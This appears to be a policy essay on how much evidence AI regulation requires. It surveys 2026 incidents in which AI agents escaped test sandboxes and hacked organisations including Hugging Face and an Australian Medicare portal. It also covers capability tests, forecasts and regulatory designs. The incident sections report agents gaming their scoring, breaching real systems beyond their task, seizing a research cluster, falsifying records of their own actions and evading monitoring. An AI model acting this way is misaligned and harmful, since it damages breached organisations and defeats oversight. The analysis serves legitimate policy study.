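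The thresholds also depend on the size of the loss. If L is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold for acting now rather than preparing first drops from about 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The median forecaster would still choose to prepare first, while the median AI expert would want the law at once.

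## The evidence that AI could cause severe harm

The experts in that tournament gave their estimates in 2022, before most of the evidence about frontier AI existed. Since then, AI agents have broken into real organisations, government testers have watched models take over simulated company networks, and researchers have measured how fast models are improving. An incident proves that a kind of harm can happen, though usually on a small scale. A test shows what a model can do in an artificial environment. A trend is evidence of danger from future models only if it continues and what researchers measured is related to harm.

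### Harm that has already happened

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on 898 hacking exercises. Each required an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, agents stuck on the unsolved exercises began leaving each other messages, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how OpenAI would score them.

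Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In OpenAI's written record of its models' reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined in because the results might help the others. The attack did nothing for their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't contain the check for cheating that they were trying to get round.

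OpenAI says in its technical report that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets, but on 16 July it was still checking whether customers' data was safe. The damage was that of an ordinary data breach, but the breach was unusual because no person had planned it or told the agents to do it.

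Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. By then the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

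It is less clear how much the incident shows about AI that people use. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

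The outside investigation has gaps too. By agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how far the intrusion went or whether the safeguards were adequate, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They found no case of the model lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

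OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up six where a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. There were three victims:

- Four of the runs hit the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
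- In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

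Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, this was false. The company therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That explanation fits the first hours of a run better than the later ones, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on each time. The overall rate, about one run in 23,500, is not very informative, because many of those runs may never have had an open connection to misuse.

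The agents in all of these tests had instructions to hack something, but the agent that broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurer, did not. It was looking for figures on public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. When it couldn't get them by normal means, it broke in and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, took credentials or deleted anything. The harm was slight, but the case is still worrying because companies give agents research tasks like this one every day.

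The Medicare breach happened on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for a day and a half. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

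Long delays seem to be normal. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that by 30 October Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, had listed 59 public incidents of agents doing harm their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The list contains only incidents that companies chose to reveal or outsiders found, so it can't show how common they are. But the delays matter for s, the chance that a warning comes early enough to legislate. A government that plans to wait for warnings may get plenty of them, but they will come months late and without the details needed to write a rule.

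There is less evidence of people using agents to do such damage on purpose. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a reported breach that Spain's data protection agency was investigating in September, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and read personal data. David Kennedy, a former government hacker, said on CNN that agents had stolen a client's data and encrypted its entire file system in 14 minutes. He didn't name the client, and nobody has independently verified his account, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*.

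### Capabilities shown in tests

Tests can measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks when someone wants it to. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and now runs simulations of attacks on whole networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a replica of a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It also solved 73 per cent of shorter, expert-level exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

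In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version's improvement over the earlier version's three could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder notes that no model, including the earlier Mythos, had solved it before. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so a government that tests each model only once, at its release, could miss a change like this.

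These simulated networks had no defenders and no security monitoring, so breaking into them showed that the model has some skill at attacking networks, but not that it could breach a defended one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concludes from the April results that the model can't reliably attack well-protected networks by itself. That goes a little too far, since a test without defences can't show whether the model would succeed or fail against them. AISI is building harder simulations that include active defences.

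The Hugging Face break-in provides some of the missing evidence, because the company had real monitoring and staff. The agents still got deep into its systems, but they did so in large numbers over several days, and the company's own AI-assisted monitoring caught them. Hugging Face then closed the holes and rebuilt the affected machines.

Developers also test their models against thresholds they set themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its safety framework. The rating had a commercial cost, because OpenAI restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and this makes the announcement harder to dismiss as a way of advertising the model's power. The finding also agrees with AISI's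 results for other models, though it still rests on OpenAI's judgement of its own product by its own standard.

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker, partly because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. Researchers instead measure whether AI helps people with parts of the work. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

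The only randomized trial of AI help for novices in a real laboratory found no benefit. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with or without AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial is a useful check on tests where a model answers written questions about biology, because those tests don't measure whether a person can carry out the laboratory work.

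But the trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial could have missed a near-doubling of the success rate. The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested only novices. Trained biologists have manual skills that novices lack and might get more out of a model's advice.

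### Harm inferred from trends

Most forecasts of severe harm assume that models will soon do much more than they can now. The most often cited measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR measures their length by how long skilled people need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

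METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. In March it had also corrected an error in its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The measure is therefore least reliable for the models that worry people most, and it cannot show whether progress sped up, slowed down or held steady after the spring of 2026.

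The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a month of work, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that is ten months. At four months, which is closer to later estimates by AISI and Anthropic, it is a little over a year, and at seven months it is almost two years. All three periods are short compared with the several years that Congress may need to pass a law, so even the slowest of these trends supports premise 2.

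METR's time-horizon results give less support to premise 1. A model with a one-month horizon completes programming tasks that would take a person a month only half the time, and a failed step in a real attack may alert the victim. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike most of what a person would need to do to cause a catastrophe. A longer horizon makes severe harm more plausible, but it doesn't show who would cause it or whether defenders with the same models would stop them.

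Experts who look at the same trends disagree by decades about when highly capable AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast was 2050, and the institute's best forecasters said 2047. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly 60 per cent odds that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

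The two questions differ, so the gap is smaller than the dates suggest. An AI might automate AI research long before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants. Clark also works for a company whose value depends on rapid progress. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. None of these dates is a forecast of harm. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 might think it will be safe, while a person might fear a cyberattack next year from a much less capable system even if they don't expect AGI until 2050.

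### Which risks are still speculative

Cyber harm is much less speculative than it was at the start of 2026. AI agents have broken into companies and a government service, sometimes without anyone asking them to attack anything, and models can take over an undefended network from start to finish. Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is still speculative, because no known incident has caused damage on that scale. Agents would have to stay in many organisations' systems at once while defenders failed to remove them. Hugging Face did remove the agents from its systems, but the organisations that Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

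Mass-casualty biological harm from AI remains largely speculative. There has been no incident, the one laboratory trial found no benefit from using AI, and Anthropic judged one of its strongest models to be below its threshold for novel weapons. However, the trial is too small and too old to reassure anyone about current models. Governments mostly lack evidence on this risk, and a larger trial with newer models would be more useful than more forecasts.

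Loss of human control is the hardest harm to classify. It occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can't stop them. The agents at OpenAI did several things that people who fear this outcome had predicted. They cooperated without permission, attacked the infrastructure meant to contain them, and experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators writes in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

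However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the record suggests that they had any further goal. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program, and the faked records that the investigators found were small and obvious trials. OpenAI also began shutting the agents down on the day its alarm went off. If people can switch a system off once they notice it, they still control it in the most important sense. But OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. The company and the investigators had also agreed to leave out some questions, including whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

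## How much evidence a law should require

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma for legislators. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, from January 2025, warned that early measures might turn out ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that they might do harm.

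Evidence comes slowly, partly because scientists can't yet explain why a model gives a particular answer and partly because developers don't share much of what they know. Commercial pressure and slow institutions make both problems worse. The report is also behind, since it covers work published before December 2025 and so leaves out the break-ins of 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report recommends no particular policy. It describes how companies and governments manage risk, including through incident reporting and if-then rules, and finds little evidence of how well these measures work in practice. People who disagree about regulation could therefore work on the report together. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who take different positions below, both belong to the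 writing group, and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser.

The dilemma gives no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. It also makes the choice look starker than it is, because a legislature can pass a small law, or one designed to produce the missing evidence.

### Evidence before rules

Some people want more evidence before governments regulate AI. Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told the White House that "very little evidence exists about what and even whether to regulate". The three work at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, but wrote for themselves. They think that in AI, as in any other policy area, a government should find out what the market gets wrong, and then whether the benefits of correcting it would exceed the costs. If an AI system makes biased decisions, for instance, officials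 should ask whether a person would have been more biased, and whether developers would fix the bias themselves once somebody had measured it.

Wallsten and colleagues also worry about haste. In the roughly two years to March 2025, American legislators introduced over 1,400 AI bills, many of which they consider badly reasoned. President Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, both singled out models above a threshold of training computation, which Wallsten and colleagues call arbitrary.

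They are right that measurement matters, because a legislature that can't say what it is measuring can't tell later whether its law worked or when to repeal it. But they don't say how much evidence would be enough. They would get the evidence from publicly funded research and from measurement standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, without requiring developers to hand anything over. They do want the government to study catastrophic risks, which they call very improbable. But they also say that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, which would make "very improbable" a guess too.

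### Why a high bar can reward ignorance

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar demands for evidence from Newsom, members of Congress, academics and investors. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable. But they object that if the standard is high enough, nobody will collect the evidence needed to meet it, and a company that avoids looking for dangers will also avoid regulation.

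Companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so researchers elsewhere could learn little from it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer can use the document in court. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about this. The long delays before companies disclosed the agent incidents of 2026 fit their account well.

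Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but a model that passes may still describe the group in subtly worse terms. Harms without precedent are even harder to measure. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a record of nine safe flights had helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. That record was weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row one time in twenty.

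According to Casper and colleagues, the researchers who might fill these gaps are not neutral either. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. In 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, the authors stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethics.

These biases mostly hide harm, but other biases exaggerate it. A company can advertise a model by calling it dangerous, and researchers who fear catastrophe tend to study it. Much of the strongest evidence of cyber harm came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Biased evidence is therefore a good reason to seek better evidence from people with no stake in the answer, but it doesn't show that the hidden facts would reveal harm.

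Casper and colleagues also compare AI with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries called for more research to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter that members of Congress wrote about SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the speakers weren't equally wrong. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had endorsed the finding. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties, so the members of Congress were right to say it was missing. The comparison works better as a warning about people who ask for evidence and also oppose the laws that would produce it.

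Casper and colleagues would pass those laws immediately. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to pass a process rule sooner.

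They list 15 such measures. Among other things, governments would set up public AI institutes and protect whistleblowers, and developers would register their models, assess risks, submit to outside assessment, and report incidents, security measures and shutdown procedures. Courts could also compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give every developer a reason to do at least as well as the others. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had only one, a public institute.

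### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted risks to meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues call the article's goals too vague to act on and point out that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The disagreement is narrower than this criticism suggests, because Casper and colleagues also accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules.

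*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in its final version in June 2025, narrowed the disagreement further. Newsom had requested the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani was also one of its lead writers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill. They drew the evidence dilemma from the first International AI Safety Report and, like Casado, recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk. Like Casper and colleagues, they used tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings, but they said they did not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as those industries.

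They count predictions as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Officials who waited for visible damage would have ignored good evidence for years. But climate modellers could rely on well-understood physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a comparable theory of AI. A simulated attack on a company network, like a crash test, shows what happens under one set of conditions.

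Governments should therefore pass laws that generate evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from around the world, similarly calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". A law can generate evidence in several ways.

Governments can encourage or require developers to test their models before release and to let outsiders test them too. A reassuring result means little unless readers know how much time and access the testers had, who paid them, and whether they could publish everything they found, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not.

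The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers, rated 14 AI companies in 2024 and found most of them poor at telling the public how they reduce risks. Many transparency laws, including the EU's AI Act, require companies to report safety information mainly to governments. That protects secrets, but journalists, academics and campaigners also need the information because they often discover harms first. Whistleblower protection helps when a company leaves something out of its disclosures.

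The United States already has an incident-reporting system for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. To set up a similar system for harm caused by AI after release, legislators must decide who has to report, what counts as an incident, and who gets to see the reports. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing agencies could deal with some of the problems these reports reveal without new powers over AI.

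**Protection for outside researchers.** A researcher testing whether a criminal could get past a model's safeguards has to try to get past them herself, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. She risks losing her account or being sued. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee against legal action for people who follow set rules and disclose their findings responsibly. This may be the least burdensome measure of all, since companies would only have to refrain from punishing people who do useful work.

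Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and make software more secure, which would reduce the risk from attackers whether or not those attackers use AI. The case for these measures depends less on forecasts of AI progress than the case for restricting models does. But in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little research on how well such measures work against harm from AI, so the evidence for them is weaker than their common-sense appeal suggests.

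Experts disagree even about what would prove that a model makes a biological attack more likely. Scientific panels like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could help settle such questions. Governments can also decide in advance how to respond to particular findings, so that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still work on the same law.

### A standard that depends on the law

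The amount of evidence a law requires should depend on how burdensome it is and how easily it can be repealed. Legislators need little evidence to adopt a light duty that they can repeal, because they lose little if they are wrong. They need much more for a burdensome ban that will last for years.

Suppose a law costs c a year. If the danger turns out not to be real, legislators take T years to repeal the law and waste cT. If the danger is real, the law does good worth B, after its costs. With p as the chance that the danger is real, legislators should pass the law if pB > (1 − p)cT, which is the same as

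p > cT / (B + cT).

The right-hand side is the standard of evidence, the lowest chance of danger that justifies the law. The table gives this standard for three measures. The figures are invented and use the same scale as the earlier example, where the loss was 1,000.

| Measure | Cost per year (c) | Years until repeal (T) | Benefit if the danger is real (B) | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
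| Disclosure duty | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 4.8% |
| Mandatory testing before release | 2 | 5 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Halt on training | 50 | 5 | 500 | 33% |

The time until repeal matters as much as the yearly cost. If we could rely on legislators to end an unnecessary halt after one year, the chance of danger needed to justify it would fall from 33 to 9 per cent. A disclosure duty that nobody repealed for fifty years would need a 33 per cent chance of danger, the same as the five-year halt.

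The case for a disclosure duty is already strong enough. Its supporters need to show only that catastrophe is a serious possibility and that developers know things the public doesn't. Large developers have publicly promised to do much of what the duty would require, so the added burden is small. The duty would be useful even if the danger isn't real, because reassuring results would be a reason not to pass anything stricter. The formula doesn't include this benefit, so the true threshold is lower than the one in the table. Because published details could help attackers, Casper and colleagues would give the public a redacted version and the authorities the full one.

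Mandatory testing requires evidence that models can do something dangerous and that tests can detect it. The evidence of danger is good for cyberattacks and much weaker for biological weapons, but tests are unreliable for every kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. They also describe an experiment in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories. These models still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

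A law that makes developers test their models and report the results is still easy to defend, because even an imperfect test adds to what people know. Forbidding the release of any model that fails turns this process rule into a substantive one, which is harder to justify, at least until testers can say what a failing score means in practice. The case for such a ban is strongest for cyberattacks, where officials can compare test results with real incidents.

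A halt on training needs the most evidence. Its supporters have to show that training or testing more capable models is dangerous even if nobody releases them. The Hugging Face attack supports this claim, because most of the agents ran on a research model that a rule about releases wouldn't have covered. Supporters also have to show that a narrower rule, such as a duty to monitor agents during tests, wouldn't be enough, and that developers in other countries wouldn't carry on, but the attack isn't evidence for either claim.

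Two people can agree about the evidence and how to weigh it, and still disagree about a halt because one thinks there is more to lose. If B is 5,000 instead of 500, the threshold for a five-year halt falls to 4.8 per cent, as low as the one for disclosure in the table.

### Whether small duties stay small

The graded standard favours small duties only if legislators can repeal them, and critics doubt that legislators will do so. The California report uses the internet as an example of how early choices last. Engineers designed the first internet protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained afterwards because so much already depended on the original design. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider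 safety early. The example also supports the critics, since a badly designed early rule could last just as long.

Critics also fear that a small duty will lead to larger ones, and even a slight chance of this can matter a great deal. Suppose that if the danger isn't real, a disclosure duty adds a one-in-fifty chance that legislators will later impose a five-year halt. The halt would waste 250, so the duty's expected waste rises from 0.5 to 5.5, and the threshold for passing it rises from 4.8 to 35 per cent.

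Casper and colleagues concede that regulation does creep, but reply that a reporting duty can't bring about the next law by itself. Legislators would have to pass that law after seeing the reports, and a democracy shouldn't need protection from information about the products its citizens use. This is a good reply as long as the information is balanced. But incident reports record only failures, so legislators who read nothing else may see more danger than there is. They would get a fairer picture if governments also measured AI's benefits, as Wallsten and colleagues recommend. An expiry date would help too, because supporters of the duty would have to win a new vote to keep it.

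Small duties can also make larger ones harder to impose. From 1966, US tobacco companies had to print a warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". They had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. AI companies could similarly cite a disclosure law as proof that nothing more is needed. Disclosure might also make an unnecessary halt less likely by showing that models are safer than people feared. Without it, legislators considering a halt after a frightening incident would have to rely on whatever the company chose to tell them.

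## What regulation requires of a government, and what governments can do now

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban artificial superintelligence, and in November 2026 the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ban. She agreed that AI carries risks but didn't know how the city would identify a violation, what regulatory authority it had, or what enforcement would require (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, 2026). She also worried that officials might have to monitor people's private digital activity. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city couldn't currently enforce it but hoped it would prompt other cities to act.

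A national government has more authority than a city, but it has to answer the same questions before it can administer a law competently. Strict measures need more evidence than light ones, as well as more expert staff, more information, stronger legal powers, more secure facilities and faster decisions.

### Publishing, reporting and auditing

To require companies to publish safety policies, a government must define which companies are covered, set a penalty, and have somebody check that each company has published something. A few lawyers could do this, but they couldn't judge whether a policy is any good or whether the company follows it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported on AI safety in November 2026, heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society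 for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Former employees also told the committee that commercial pressure, contracts and the money at stake can discourage staff from raising concerns. A publication law would work better if employees could safely tell an official that their company was ignoring its own policy. But that official would need the power to investigate and the staff to do it, so even the lightest measure requires more of a government than it appears to.

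Confidential reporting depends on the people who receive the reports. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union all presume a recipient "that can attribute, contain, and remediate what is reported". When OpenAI emailed the Australian government to report that its agent had broken into a Medicare portal, nobody read the email for a day and a half. An agency that takes reports seriously needs staff on duty at weekends, specialists who can tell a dangerous incident from a trivial one, and a secure system for storing reports. The storage must be secure because a description of how a model got past its safeguards would also help an attacker.

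The number of reports can also rise suddenly. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An office staffed for an average month would have had more than six times its usual number of reports to handle. Attacks may not have risen as much, since organisations may have become better at recognising them or more willing to report them, but officials have to read the reports either way.

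Independent audits move some of the work to private firms. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Illinois Senate voted 52–5 for a bill that would require large developers to adopt a transparency framework, employ third-party auditors and report on their models' catastrophic risks. Under such a law, the government has to decide who is qualified to audit, stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and make sure auditors get the access they need. The Commons committee heard that independent evaluators currently have no guaranteed access.

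Someone also has to check the auditors. If officials repeat one audit in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who does three careless audits has a 73 per cent chance of escaping notice. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials could repeat every audit instead, but that would take almost as many experts as doing the audits themselves.

### Testing and licensing

Mandatory testing before release can mean that developers run the tests and the government checks the results, or that the government runs its own tests. To run its own, the government needs the model weeks before the public gets it, preferably in a version without safeguards, so that testers can see what it would do for somebody who had removed them. It also needs computers secure enough to prevent the model from being stolen. To test for help with biological weapons, it needs scientists with security clearance who can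 recognise a dangerous answer.

For a rough estimate of how many people this might take, suppose that eight developers each release four models a year, and that a team of ten needs six weeks to test each one. That is 192 weeks of work for one team. A team that works 45 weeks a year can do less than a quarter of it, so the government would need more than 40 testers. It would need additional people to improve the tests and to retest models that had changed since their release. If several companies released models in the same month, it would need still more, or the companies would have to wait.

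Licensing adds a decision that officials must be able to defend in court. It also changes the effect of a staff shortage. When an agency that only receives reports is understaffed, dangerous models reach the public because nobody has read the reports. An understaffed licensing agency instead keeps harmless models off the market while they wait for approval. Companies will then press for quicker approvals, and officials who give in may approve models they haven't properly examined.

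The Commons committee came close to recommending a licensing regime. It called for a new regulator with powers to require independent verification of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. These powers would apply during development, so they would also cover unreleased research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

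Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Separating testing from enforcement may make companies more open with AISI's scientists, who couldn't punish them. But the regulator would need its own experts to understand AISI's evidence, and it would have to hire them from the same small pool.

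### A coordinated slowdown

A slowdown requires proof that competitors are slowing down too, which no company can provide alone. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out an early scheme for a coordinated slowdown. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers hear of it and pause as well. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. The scheme can be voluntary, but a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.

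Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. The safety policy of his own company, Anthropic, shows why the first step matters for the others. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the policy now makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. If every developer adopts that condition, none will slow down until there is an inspector they all trust.

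A government would have to supply or supervise that inspector. The inspector's staff would see the trade secrets of competing companies, so they would need strict rules on confidentiality and probably on which jobs they could take afterwards. The government might also have to exempt the companies from competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. And it would need partners abroad, since it has no authority over developers in other countries.

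A government would also have to define what it was slowing down. Computation is the easiest thing to check, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that developers have also made models much better at complex problems through further training after the main run and through extra computation when people use them. A limit on the main training run wouldn't cover either method. A limit on capabilities would cover the improvements from both, but inspectors would have to keep testing models throughout development.

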